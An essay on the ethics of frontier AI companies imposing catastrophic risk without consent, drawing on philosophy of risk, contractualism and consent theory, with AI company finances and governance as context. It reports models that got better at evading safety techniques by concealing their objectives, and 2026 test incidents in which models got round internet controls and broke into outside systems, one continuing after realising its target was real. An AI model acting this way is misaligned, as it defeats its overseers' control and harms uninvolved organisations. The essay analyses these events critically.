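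Limited liability changes the traditional picture of the residual claimant, because shareholders keep everything left over in good years but cover the shortfall in bad years only up to a fixed sum. The argument that whoever bears the loss may keep the gain therefore supports their claim to the profits only when losses stay within that sum.

Large investors can also diversify. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, has bought Anthropic shares too. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells a rival model, Gemini. If one laboratory beats another, such an investor's gains on one holding can offset its losses on the other. People exposed to the danger cannot offset it in this way, because each additional laboratory adds to it. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 14%.

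### What founders and staff can lose

Anthropic's founders took their largest personal risk in 2021, when they started a company that might have failed. They risk much less now. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, each of them sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for some $280 million, and would keep that money if the company collapsed. All seven have made a legally non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave them with about $4 billion each. They could also lose their reputations, and Anthropic lists Amodei's among the risks to its business.

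Employees mostly hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reported that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, so an option was worth about $80 when the shares sold for $83. If the shares had become worthless, employees could have let the options lapse without losing any savings, though they would have lost the pay they could have earned elsewhere and perhaps some years of their careers.

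The gains were large even for recent hires. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Noah Smith, 2026) quotes an estimate that employees who joined in 2026 would each hold $10 million to $20 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, and notes that its actual value was about 80% of that. A few months of work is a small stake compared with such a sum. Someone who joined in 2021 took a bigger risk, so the argument from risk fits that person better.

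Coxon is the only person in this story who gave up a fortune. New employees must stay at Anthropic for six months before any shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and he resigned after four because he refused to go on with work that he thought endangered everyone. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. His loss makes his warning more believable. It also shows that unvested shares are an odd kind of stake. The surest way to lose them is to leave, so they give employees a reason to stay even when they have come to fear what they are building.

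### Money at risk and votes

The fifth premise of the developers' argument was that whoever bears the loss should also decide. Anthropic did not organise itself that way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its preliminary prospectus, describes a single share owned by a company the seven founders set up. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but has no economic rights. Amazon and Google, which invested tens of billions of dollars, hold non-voting shares that generally gain a vote only if sold to an unrelated buyer.

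The founders have a great deal of money in the company, but together they own about an eighth of the shares, less than Amazon does. The investors have no cause for complaint, because they freely agreed to let the founders control the company. But the founders' control then rests on that agreement, so they cannot also argue that control belongs to whoever has the most to lose.

A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of its board. The company says it created the trust to help balance its goals as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects alongside profit. So Anthropic has given some control to people because they have no money at stake. It is uncertain how much control they have, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust.

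### What everyone else can lose

Microsoft would have survived the loss of $13 billion, and a bankrupt founder can start another company. An extinction would kill about eight billion people and leave no one to compensate for any part of the loss.

Disempowerment would take something else from people: the ability to make a difference by voting a government out, refusing a job or keeping a technology out of their town. They could no longer correct the mistakes of whoever, or whatever, was in charge.

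About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. They list extinction as a danger to an investment, alongside a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz complained that the filing plays down existential risk, mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice. Someone considering a share at $83 could still read the warnings and decide not to buy, but people who will never own a share also face the risk of extinction and cannot decline it.

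They may also find it harder to learn how large the danger is. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models follow their makers' aims "may decline as a result."

### The reply that developers are in the same boat

Developers can reply that extinction would kill them and their families too, so they are not risking only other people's lives. This is true and somewhat reassuring, because people who expect to share a catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent it, just as a pilot who would die in a crash has a strong reason to fly carefully.

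Developers share the catastrophic risk they create, but they do not bear it in anyone's place. A firefighter who enters a burning house takes on danger so that the people inside can escape it. A restaurant owner absorbs losses that would otherwise reduce her cook's wages. Amodei would also die in an AI catastrophe, but that makes no one outside Anthropic safer. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a village endangers himself as well as the villagers, which gives them no reason to be grateful.

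People also don't take on this risk by joining an AI company. Resigning did not change Coxon's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. If exposure to extinction earned people a share of the returns, everyone alive would have earned the same share. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing. Split equally among eight billion people, that would be about $190 each, or about $1 million in total for the company's 5,300 employees.

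The reply fails completely if disempowerment means that power passes to the few people who direct advanced AI. The developers might be among those few, and would gain power as everyone else lost it. Smith reports that Anthropic's founders and employees already own as much wealth as the poorest third of Americans combined. Wealth is not political control, and many of these people would be horrified to have such power, but they can't claim to share a danger from which they might gain.

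### Why the decision-maker accepts more risk

Even people who would lose exactly the same thing in a catastrophe can disagree about how much danger to accept, because they do not expect the same gains. Suppose a venture has two possible outcomes. If it succeeds, person *i* gains g. If it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p, person *i* loses L. The expected result for that person is

(1 − p)g − pL.

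On self-interest alone, person *i* accepts the venture only when this is more than zero, which is the same as

p < g/(g + L).

Let L be 40 for everyone, which one could think of as forty good years of life. The gains are in the same units. The last column gives each person's expected result if the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

| Person | Gain (g) | Highest acceptable p | Expected result at p = 20% |
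|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 20 | 20/60, or 33% | +8 |
| Bystander | 5 | 5/45, or 11% | −4 |
| Someone who gains nothing | 0 | 0 | −8 |

These numbers are invented, so the limits don't measure how much risk real people would accept, but the pattern does not depend on them. If L were 400, the shareholder's limit would fall to 4.8% and the bystander's to 1.2%. When the possible loss is much larger than the gain, the limit is close to g/L, so a person who gains four times as much will accept about four times the risk.

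g does not rise in proportion to money. A founder's $20 billion does not improve life a million times as much as $20,000 would, and founders who give most of it away will keep a smaller private gain. That narrows the gap between them and the bystander, though they still have fame and influence over where some $16 billion each goes. The model also assumes that people are selfish. Developers who gave everyone's losses full weight would not accept more danger just because they personally stood to gain, though they might point to the total benefit to society, which the model leaves out.

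It also leaves out ordinary business failure, in which the company goes bankrupt and nobody dies. This is the risk Nadella was talking about. Let q be its probability and s the money the shareholder would lose. The shareholder's limit becomes

((1 − q)g − qs)/(g + L).

With q at 30% and s at 2, the limit is about 22%, compared with about 23% if the shareholder had no money at stake. The stake therefore accounts for only one percentage point of the drop from 33%, and the smaller chance of a gain accounts for the rest. Having money to lose makes an investor only slightly more cautious about a catastrophe.

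Having money at stake can even make a catastrophe more likely, because shareholders can protect their money in ways that increase the danger to everyone else. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's central plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Suppose that moving faster cuts the chance of ordinary failure from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 7%. The shareholder's expected result rises from 10.4 to 11.4, while the bystander's falls from 1.25 to 0.85 and that of the person who gains nothing falls from −2 to −2.8.

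The model explains why a self-interested decision-maker would accept more danger than most of the people exposed to it, but it does not determine who has the right to decide. Imagine a patient who has two years to live and hopes that advanced AI will find a cure that would add ten more. With g at 10 and L at 2, the patient's limit is 83%, far above the shareholder's. A child with 80 years to lose and 5 to gain has a limit of about 6%. The patient's hope is reasonable, but it gives the patient no authority to accept an 83% chance of catastrophe on the child's behalf.

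## When exposing other people to a risk wrongs them

If the AI companies' gamble succeeds, a child with 80 years ahead of her will live them, perhaps in better health than her parents did. A developer could then argue that she has nothing to complain about, since nobody injured her or took anything from her, and she was too young to be afraid.

Most people reject this reply in smaller cases. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk, swerves, and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam gets home just as he would have if Beth had taken a taxi, yet many people would say that she wronged him. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single very heavy load unless someone reinforces it first. Nobody does, and the bridge holds. Judged purely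 by its result, the decision not to reinforce the bridge was correct, but few people would agree.

Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong to endanger someone who ends up unharmed. Some of their explanations don't apply to a company that risks strangers' lives while wishing them well.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The simplest explanation is that exposing someone to danger already harms them. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". On her view, a worker who breathes asbestos for years and never falls ill has suffered a risk-harm but no outcome-harm. If she is right, and the developers' own estimates of catastrophic risk are roughly correct, AI companies have already harmed everyone alive, even if no catastrophe occurs.

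Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denied that risks are harms. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) illustrates his argument with a toxin in workplace air that makes about 25% of the men who breathe it seriously ill. Each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin make him ill or lacks them, and a man who lacks them was never going to fall ill. So the 25% describes the group, and we apply it to individuals only because we cannot tell who has the traits. Perry concluded that the risk adds nothing to what actually happens to each man.

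Most philosophers agree with Perry on this point. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risks are rarely if ever harmful, so their moral importance must come from something else. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, concedes that this is the dominant view but argues that unwanted risks can harm people.

Developers might welcome Perry's conclusion, but he also thought that imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights. He argued that because people have a strong interest in not being harmed, they also have an interest in that interest being secure, and rights can protect both. So Beth may have treated Adam unacceptably even if she didn't harm him.

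The law is more lenient. Negligence law generally gives no redress to people endangered by carelessness but not hurt. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Ronen Perry, 2022) calls this rule deep-rooted and challenges it. The rule only limits who can sue, so a drunk driver who hits nobody can still lose her licence.

### Lost options and lost respect

John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, agrees with Perry that a risk is not a harm, but thinks it can diminish a person's autonomy. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), he compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if the walker takes another route and never learns of the trap. Beth likewise took a safe option away from Adam, because for a moment one step towards the kerb could have killed him.

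In a review of the book for Jotwell, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons admired this account but doubted that lost options are the real problem. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does changes the odds. None of the patient's options has become riskier than any other, but the surgeon has clearly done something terrible.

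The danger of extinction from AI resembles the sponge example. Moving to another country, refusing to use chatbots or resigning from Anthropic makes nobody safer. Oberdiek could answer that every option has become less safe, which is worse than losing one option. But then the complaint is simply that people might die, and describing it as a loss of options adds little. His account is more useful for disempowerment, where people fear losing their choices.

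Adriana Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that some imposed risks are both wrongs and harms. Her main case is someone who raises the chance of an injury because they want it to happen. Acting for that reason is wrong unless something like self-defence justifies it. It also harms the victim, because people have an interest in being treated as moral equals, and targeting them damages that interest whether or not the attack succeeds. She gives the example of someone shooting at a patient in a coma. The shooter wrongs the patient, which is hard to explain on Oberdiek's account because the patient has no options to lose.

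AI developers do not want to kill anyone, so they fall outside Placani's main case. They are more like Martin, in another of her examples, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing track to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if a driver crashed. Martin intends to increase the danger but not to cause harm. Placani thinks reckless and negligent risks can also damage people's dignity, but she does not try to determine which ones do.

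Her test can still be applied to developers. Those who spend heavily on safety show some regard for the people they endanger, and it would be unfair to compare them with someone firing a gun. But concern for strangers has to make some difference to the decision. A researcher who thinks the work has a 10% chance of killing everyone shows other people little respect if the company would have done exactly the same had those people not mattered.

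### The paralysis problem

Anyone who defends a right against imposed risk has to answer a question from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If harming someone would violate their rights, how small a chance of that harm also violates them? Suppose a woman's right not to be killed by her neighbour includes a right that he do nothing to make her death more likely. He then violates her rights whenever he drives through town. By the same reasoning, a cook whose stove might set fire to the flat upstairs violates the rights of the people living there, and a passenger who boards a train with a cold violates those of the other passengers.

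Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that crossing a street has a non-zero chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Because even harmless-looking acts carry some remote danger, a strict right against risk would forbid almost everything people do. Rights theorists call this the paralysis problem.

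The paralysis problem gives developers a good reply to critics whose only objection to building advanced AI is that it endangers people who never agreed, because that objection also applies to cars, bakeries and hospitals. But nobody concludes from this that drunk driving is acceptable. Critics need a principle that permits ordinary driving and forbids what Beth did, and there are four main candidates.

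### A threshold of probability

The obvious proposal is a cut-off below which a chance of harm does not violate anyone's rights. Ordinary driving would fall well below it. The American road safety agency estimates that about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2024, so a ten-mile trip had roughly a one in eight million chance of ending in anyone's death.

Nozick found this answer hard to reconcile with his view of rights. On that view, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and if there is no minimum size for a harm, it seems arbitrary to set a minimum probability. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm concluded that the paralysis problem seems to rule out a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold should be and why.

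Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on what the threshold applies to. If it applies to each act separately, people can stay under it while creating a large danger together. Häggström illustrates this with AI models. Suppose a 2% chance of destroying the world were acceptable for one release. It would presumably be acceptable for the next one too, and for every rival's, and after 35 such releases extinction would be more likely than not. If the threshold applies to each person's chance of death, a one-in-a-million risk looks negligible, but imposed on eight billion people it means about 8,000 expected deaths.

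Still, the exact cut-off may not matter for AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is at least 800,000 times the risk of the ten-mile drive, and an estimate of 1% would be 80,000 times that risk. A threshold high enough to permit either would permit almost any risk. To pass this test, a developer has to dispute the probability, as LeCun does. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is comparable to that of a car journey would pass. Hubinger and Amodei cannot use that defence, because their own estimates are too high.

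### A right that gives way if someone pays

Another way to avoid paralysis holds that people may sometimes infringe a right if they compensate the person who holds it. Steigleder gives the example of using another person's property to save a life. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin. He has infringed the owner's rights without doing anything wrong, but he owes her for the window. On this view, drivers may endanger pedestrians as long as they compensate for any harm they cause.

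It is hard to decide what drivers owe the people they put at risk, and when they owe it. If a driver owes something only after an accident, then Beth owes Adam nothing, and the account no longer explains what was wrong with her driving. If a driver owes something for the danger itself, then every trip leaves the driver owing tiny amounts to hundreds of strangers, which nobody could calculate or collect. The philosopher David McCarthy nevertheless proposed that people should be liable for imposing risks. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends his proposal as a promising account of why careless people are liable at all.

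AI companies could not rely on compensating people after the accident, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate. They could compensate people for the risk itself, but they would then owe everyone alive now, including people who never buy anything from them. A developer who defends itself this way also admits that the risk infringes people's rights. Until it pays, it is like a hiker who has used someone's cabin and left the owner no way to collect compensation.

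### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. This right is defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override it. It gives way when the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. For example, a woman lets her neighbour drive through town, and in return she may drive there too. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. A man who has never learned to drive accepts danger from lorries in return for the food they deliver to shops.

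This answer is the most attractive because it explains why people put up with so much danger from one another. It is also the standard that developers have the best chance of meeting. They can say that non-users will share in new medicines and cheaper goods, just as people who can't drive benefit from lorries.

For the exchange to be fair, though, the benefits have to outweigh the danger for the person who bears it. That might be true for a dying patient who hopes for a cure, but not for a child with little to gain or for anyone who gains nothing. Hansson also requires the system as a whole to be equitable, with ways to eliminate or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A promise that everyone will eventually benefit from growth does not meet that requirement.

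Developers could also draw on an argument from Oberdiek to defend imposing risk. He argues that even Amish farmers, who reject modern transport but are still endangered by other people's cars, take part in and benefit from the general practice of imposing risks. They therefore could not reasonably reject a principle that permits activities with about the same risks and benefits as driving. Simons worries that this argument indirectly relies on adding up benefits across people, which Oberdiek criticises elsewhere.

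The farmers do impose risks of this size on others, with their horses, barn fires and wood stoves. But the argument works only for similarly dangerous activities. A developer who used it would need to show that everyone benefits from a general permission to take a 5% or 10% chance of killing all humans. Almost nobody has ever wanted to use such a permission, and everyone would be safer without it.

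Steigleder reaches a similar division by another route. He thinks people have a right to do some things that endanger others, because forbidding them would restrict freedom too much. For other dangers, he thinks generally permitting them would harm people's well-being too much, so anyone who imposes one needs sufficient reasons. Driving to work is permitted, but on the insiders' estimates, developing frontier AI requires sufficient reasons.

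### What non-users do to AI companies

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that victims should recover damages when they are injured by a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Two careful drivers create similar dangers for each other, so neither has a complaint merely because the other is on the road. A pilot flying over a house endangers the people inside, who do nothing comparable to the pilot. If the plane crashes into their roof, they are owed compensation even if nobody was careless.

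Fletcher was explaining who should pay after an accident, so his principle needs further argument to show that an act was wrong. It also works poorly when people impose equal risks on each other. Two drunk drivers on an empty road endanger each other equally, but it would be odd to say that this makes their driving acceptable. The principle is better at identifying people who impose more risk on others than others impose on them.

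AI companies do expose one another to similar risks, as car drivers do. If OpenAI's next model might escape and kill everyone at Anthropic, Anthropic's might do the same to everyone at OpenAI. Their staff chose to work in the industry, and neither company can easily complain that the other is racing.

People who don't use AI do not expose its developers to a similar risk. A schoolteacher in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot might drive an old car, and her carbon emissions affect Amodei as well as her neighbours. But nearly everyone, including AI developers, creates background dangers like these, and they are far smaller than the catastrophic risk the developers describe.

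A developer could reply that the people it endangers are already part of a dangerous world that AI companies did not create, because their governments might build nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. But some countries, such as Bolivia, have no nuclear weapons, and citizens of countries that do rarely have any influence over them. If a government's recklessness made it acceptable for a company to endanger that government's citizens, ordinary people would face a second risk because of decisions they never made.

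### The vaccine and the extinction gamble

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them together, so a thousand people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death. Nobody with a headache has a complaint as serious as the dying person's.

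This works well when everyone knows who will suffer. With risks, contractualists have to decide whether to judge a person's complaint ex ante, by their chances, or ex post, by what happens. Suppose, for example, that a vaccine prevents an illness that keeps people in bed for a week and never kills, but the vaccine kills one in a million recipients. If ten million people take it, about ten will die, and the chance that nobody dies is roughly 1 in 22,000.

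Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view. A vaccine might spare each person a week in bed but carry a one in a million chance of death, a trade many would reasonably accept. Frick argues that if it would be fine to give the vaccine to one person on a desert island, it is hard to see why it becomes wrong because many other people get the same good deal.

An ex post contractualist replies that the health ministry knows about ten people will die so that others can avoid a fever, and that not knowing their names doesn't weaken their complaints. Holm defended this position in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), though only as a view worth taking seriously. It seems to forbid many things that people value, since any large building programme or road network will also kill somebody eventually. But the ex ante view gives a ministry that wants to go ahead a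 reason not to run a cheap test that could identify the ten people in advance, because each of them would then have an overwhelming complaint.

An extinction gamble might have a 5% chance of failure, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Unlike the vaccine, it will probably kill nobody, but if it fails it will kill everyone. A defender of the gamble might therefore appeal to the ex post view, on which there will most likely be nobody with a complaint.

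Judging the gamble only by its outcome makes it acceptable if it succeeds and wrong if it fails. That repeats the mistake about the bridge, and it gives no guidance to a company that must decide beforehand. An ex post contractualist can avoid this by discounting the complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. This chance is almost 100% for the vaccine, so the discount hardly matters there, but it is 5% for the extinction gamble.

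The ex ante figure is also 5%, because either everyone dies or nobody does, so each person's chance of dying equals the chance that anyone dies. The two views therefore agree about extinction, whereas for the vaccine the ex ante probability is one in a million and the ex post probability is close to one. A developer can't escape the objection by choosing the ex ante view, which was lenient about the vaccine, because each person's risk of death is 50,000 times as large here.

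Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree again about smaller catastrophes. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at random, each person's chance of dying is 1%, but the chance that somebody dies is 10%. Ex ante contractualists would therefore judge this risk less severely than ex post contractualists.

On either view, a developer has to tell each person what they get in return for a 5% chance of death. The best answer is that advanced AI might cure diseases that some people will otherwise die of. Contractualists have to take those people's complaints as seriously as anyone's, so the argument depends on how likely the cures are and whether they require taking the risk.

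Contractualism also has trouble accounting for how many people an extinction would kill. Because it doesn't add individual complaints together, exposing one person to a 5% chance of death produces the same strongest complaint as exposing eight billion people to it. Most people would think the second act much worse. Counting expected deaths captures that difference, but Hansson shows that someone who cares only about the total has to prefer giving one person a 90% chance of death to giving a hundred people a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. A sensible judgement about AI probably has to consider both the risk each person faces and how many people face it.

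### The Trinity test

People have risked everyone's lives at least once before. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, the consensus was that it probably would not, but the stakes were so high that the project asked three of them to look more closely. They found ignition very unlikely, but their report, by Emil Konopinski and two colleagues, ends by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project exploded the bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, in the Trinity test.

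Häggström reads the report's last sentence as a warning and says the project went ahead despite it. But the report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it is better evidence of what the physicists still did not know than of what anyone had read before the test.

We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so if only the true risk counted, the Trinity test would have endangered nobody in this way. Oberdiek applies a standard close to the reasonable outsider's, and asks what evidence a reasonable person would have gathered before acting. On his view, it matters whether the physicists investigated the risk well enough, and a lucky guess would not excuse them. In their favor, they had identified a specific mechanism, could calculate how it would behave, and found that it almost certainly would not ignite the atmosphere. If the remaining chance was negligible beside the dangers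 that everyone imposes on everyone else, even Fletcher and Hansson could permit it.

Nobody outside the project had any say in taking the risk, and a farmer in Peru got nothing from the bomb in return for the danger. The defence of exposing these people to it therefore depends entirely on how small the risk was and how carefully the physicists had checked.

Today's developers cannot use that defence, because insiders such as Hubinger estimate the danger to be far higher and have no comparable calculation to rely on. Häggström compares the Konopinski report to the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a model that could copy itself would still be a long way from ending the world, and a company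 can withdraw a model, whereas nobody could reverse the ignition of the atmosphere. The main difference is that the Trinity test settled whether the atmosphere would ignite, while each new AI model has abilities that the last one lacked. The companies therefore have to assess the danger again each time, with less reason to expect the same answer.

### The test escapes of 2026

The break-ins that Newport wrote about are a small-scale example of imposed risk. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the models had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed" and called the incident a "warning shot".

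Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open, so these were not deliberate escapes. One model stopped when it eventually realised that its target was real, but an older model carried on after realising the same thing.

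Several organisations suffered an actual intrusion, so the wrong to them did not depend on risk alone. A burglar who enters a house wrongs the owner even if he takes nothing. Two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusions until the company told them on 27 July, but their systems had still been entered.

Others faced only a risk. In one run, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others before breaking into one of them. The owners of the rest probably don't know this happened, and most lost nothing. They are in Adam's position, because for a short time their safety depended on whether the model happened to find a way in.

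Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The case falls outside Placani's clearest category, since nobody at either company aimed at these victims. Negligence is a more plausible charge. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. At OpenAI, a team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the break-in, but the people who handled a related security failure in July did not grasp its significance.

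Both companies had a good reason to run the tests. A developer has to know whether a model can hack before deciding what safeguards to give it, and the public benefits from the answer. Steigleder's condition of sufficient reasons therefore favours testing, but not with the connection open, because the companies could have learned the same thing with it closed for very little extra effort or expense.

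Reciprocity gives a mixed answer. Hugging Face is part of the same industry, distributes powerful models, and benefits when developers understand what their systems can do, so it has some share in the exchange. Anthropic did not name the victims in its case, but one was a security company that had no connection with the test. The company's software picked up a malicious program that the model had published online.

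Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the harm was limited, and that both companies disclosed it, helped the victims they could reach and paused some of their tests. They could do this because the victims were still there to contact. If a more capable system escaped in the way that Hubinger fears, nobody would be able to review the records afterwards, so before the test begins, the developers would have to take whatever care they owe to other people.

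## Consent, public authorisation and unchecked power

Häggström begins with three members of a family in a taxi. As they approach a canal, the bridge starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. The passengers would politely refuse.

Häggström compares a taxi driver, who asks permission to take a risk that would save a family five minutes, with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. He thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger duty of restraint. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Four people could die in the taxi, while eight billion could die if an AI system seized control of the world. The driver also asked permission, while Altman had asked very few people or none.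 However, Häggström accepts that a new model could do far more good than saving a family five minutes, which makes the difference in stakes less one-sided.

Consent matters to the developers' claim because a gamble is fair only if everyone who could lose agreed to it. The world's eight billion people have not explicitly agreed, but developers might appeal to several other forms of consent.

### Express consent

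Someone gives express consent by learning what another person proposes and saying yes. Scientists who experiment on people have to obtain it. Under the Nuremberg Code, a set of research rules written after the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

A few people have consented to the danger of AI in roughly this way. An engineer who joins Anthropic can find out what colleagues fear, and investors can read about the danger in the prospectus. ChatGPT subscribers accept terms of service, but those terms govern their use of the product, and the catastrophe Hubinger fears would come from a later, more capable system that they might never use. The companies have not asked anyone else to consent.

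Developers could reply that they had no way to get informed consent, because nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe. Surgeons who try a new operation have the same problem, so they tell the patient that they don't know how likely it is to be fatal, and let the patient decide. Many patients would refuse for that reason, and they are entitled to.

### Tacit consent

People can also agree by their conduct. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on a Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they know what the chairman is proposing and can easily object.

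Developers might say that people who use AI, or who go on living in a society that allows it, have agreed in the same way. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume rejected this reasoning in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

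Hume's passenger could at least leave the ship, but Coxon was still in danger after resigning from Anthropic. People who have never used AI have done even less that could count as agreement, and some have never heard of the companies.

The argument that people have consented to the risk is stronger for customers, whose payments fund the next system. Someone who believes that OpenAI might kill everyone and still pays for a subscription has little ground to complain. But many people use AI because an employer or a school requires it, and most don't know that insiders have estimated the odds of extinction. Even a fully informed customer can't consent for anyone else.

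### Hypothetical consent

Imposing a risk on someone can be acceptable if they would have agreed to it. Suppose the taxi's only passenger has fallen unconscious with a heart attack, and the hospital is across the canal. If waiting for the ship meant almost certain death, the passenger would surely want the driver to jump. Doctors reason the same way when they operate on unconscious patients in an emergency.

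The driver can rely on hypothetical consent because the passenger is unconscious and he has little doubt that the passenger would agree. But pollsters regularly ask the public what it thinks about AI. If people refuse, a developer who appeals to hypothetical consent has to claim that they would agree if they were reasonable.

But reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson set his own at 2% because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other threats. Häggström does not give his own figure but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is at least five times Aaronson's limit, so even Aaronson would stop AI development at that level of risk.

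Philosophers in the contract tradition try to get around such disagreements by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two versions. John Harsanyi assumed that each person has an equal chance of being anyone, so they would all choose the rules with the best average result. John Rawls assumed that they know nothing about their chances, and argued that they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

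We can apply Harsanyi's version using the invented numbers from the earlier model, in which everyone loses 40 units in a catastrophe. Suppose that 1% of people are shareholders who gain 20, 89% are bystanders who gain 5, and 10% gain nothing. The average gain is 4.65, so Harsanyi's choosers would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 4.65/44.65, or about 10%. That is close to the lowest figure that Hubinger and Amodei give, so a small change in the assumed gains could change whether the choosers accept the risk. Rawls's version is no clearer, because the worst position is arguably an early death whether or not AI is developed, either in the catastrophe or from a disease that AI might have cured.

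The encyclopedia doubts that either device helps with real dangers, since the people facing them already know who they are. Dworkin went further, saying that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An argument that people ought to accept the gamble may show that the benefits justify the danger, but it does not show that anybody agreed.

### A veto for everyone

If everyone exposed to a risk must actually agree to it, any one of them can stop the project. One resident could forbid all the others to drive through town, which is the paralysis problem again.

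In 2006 Hansson argued against transferring informed consent from medicine to engineering and business. The builders of a dam, unlike a surgeon, cannot say precisely whom their work will affect. A single resident with a veto could also stop the dam for the whole valley, while a patient who refuses an operation does not prevent others from having theirs. Häggström describes the resulting dilemma. Giving everyone a veto would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth, but people without a veto cannot opt out, and Hansson would not call that informed consent.

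Developers are right that nobody should require them to get unanimous agreement, which no railway or power grid ever had. Hansson still thought consent might suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. This applies well to AI companies, since customers and employees are the people whose consent they can most plausibly claim.

Hansson's most important objection to asking for consent was that it presents people with a finished proposal and leaves them out of the decisions that shaped it. The taxi driver's passengers can say yes or no, but nobody has told them about the next bridge along the canal. Similarly, a choice between building superintelligence and not building it leaves out slower development and specialised systems for medicine. If people helped draw up the options, they might approve a plan that no company has offered them.

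### The Statement on Superintelligence

Groups usually avoid giving each member a veto by using a procedure, such as an election or a vote in parliament, that binds the members who lose. Häggström thinks AI companies need collective consent of this kind. He thinks they would need it even if no catastrophe occurred, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and radically change society.

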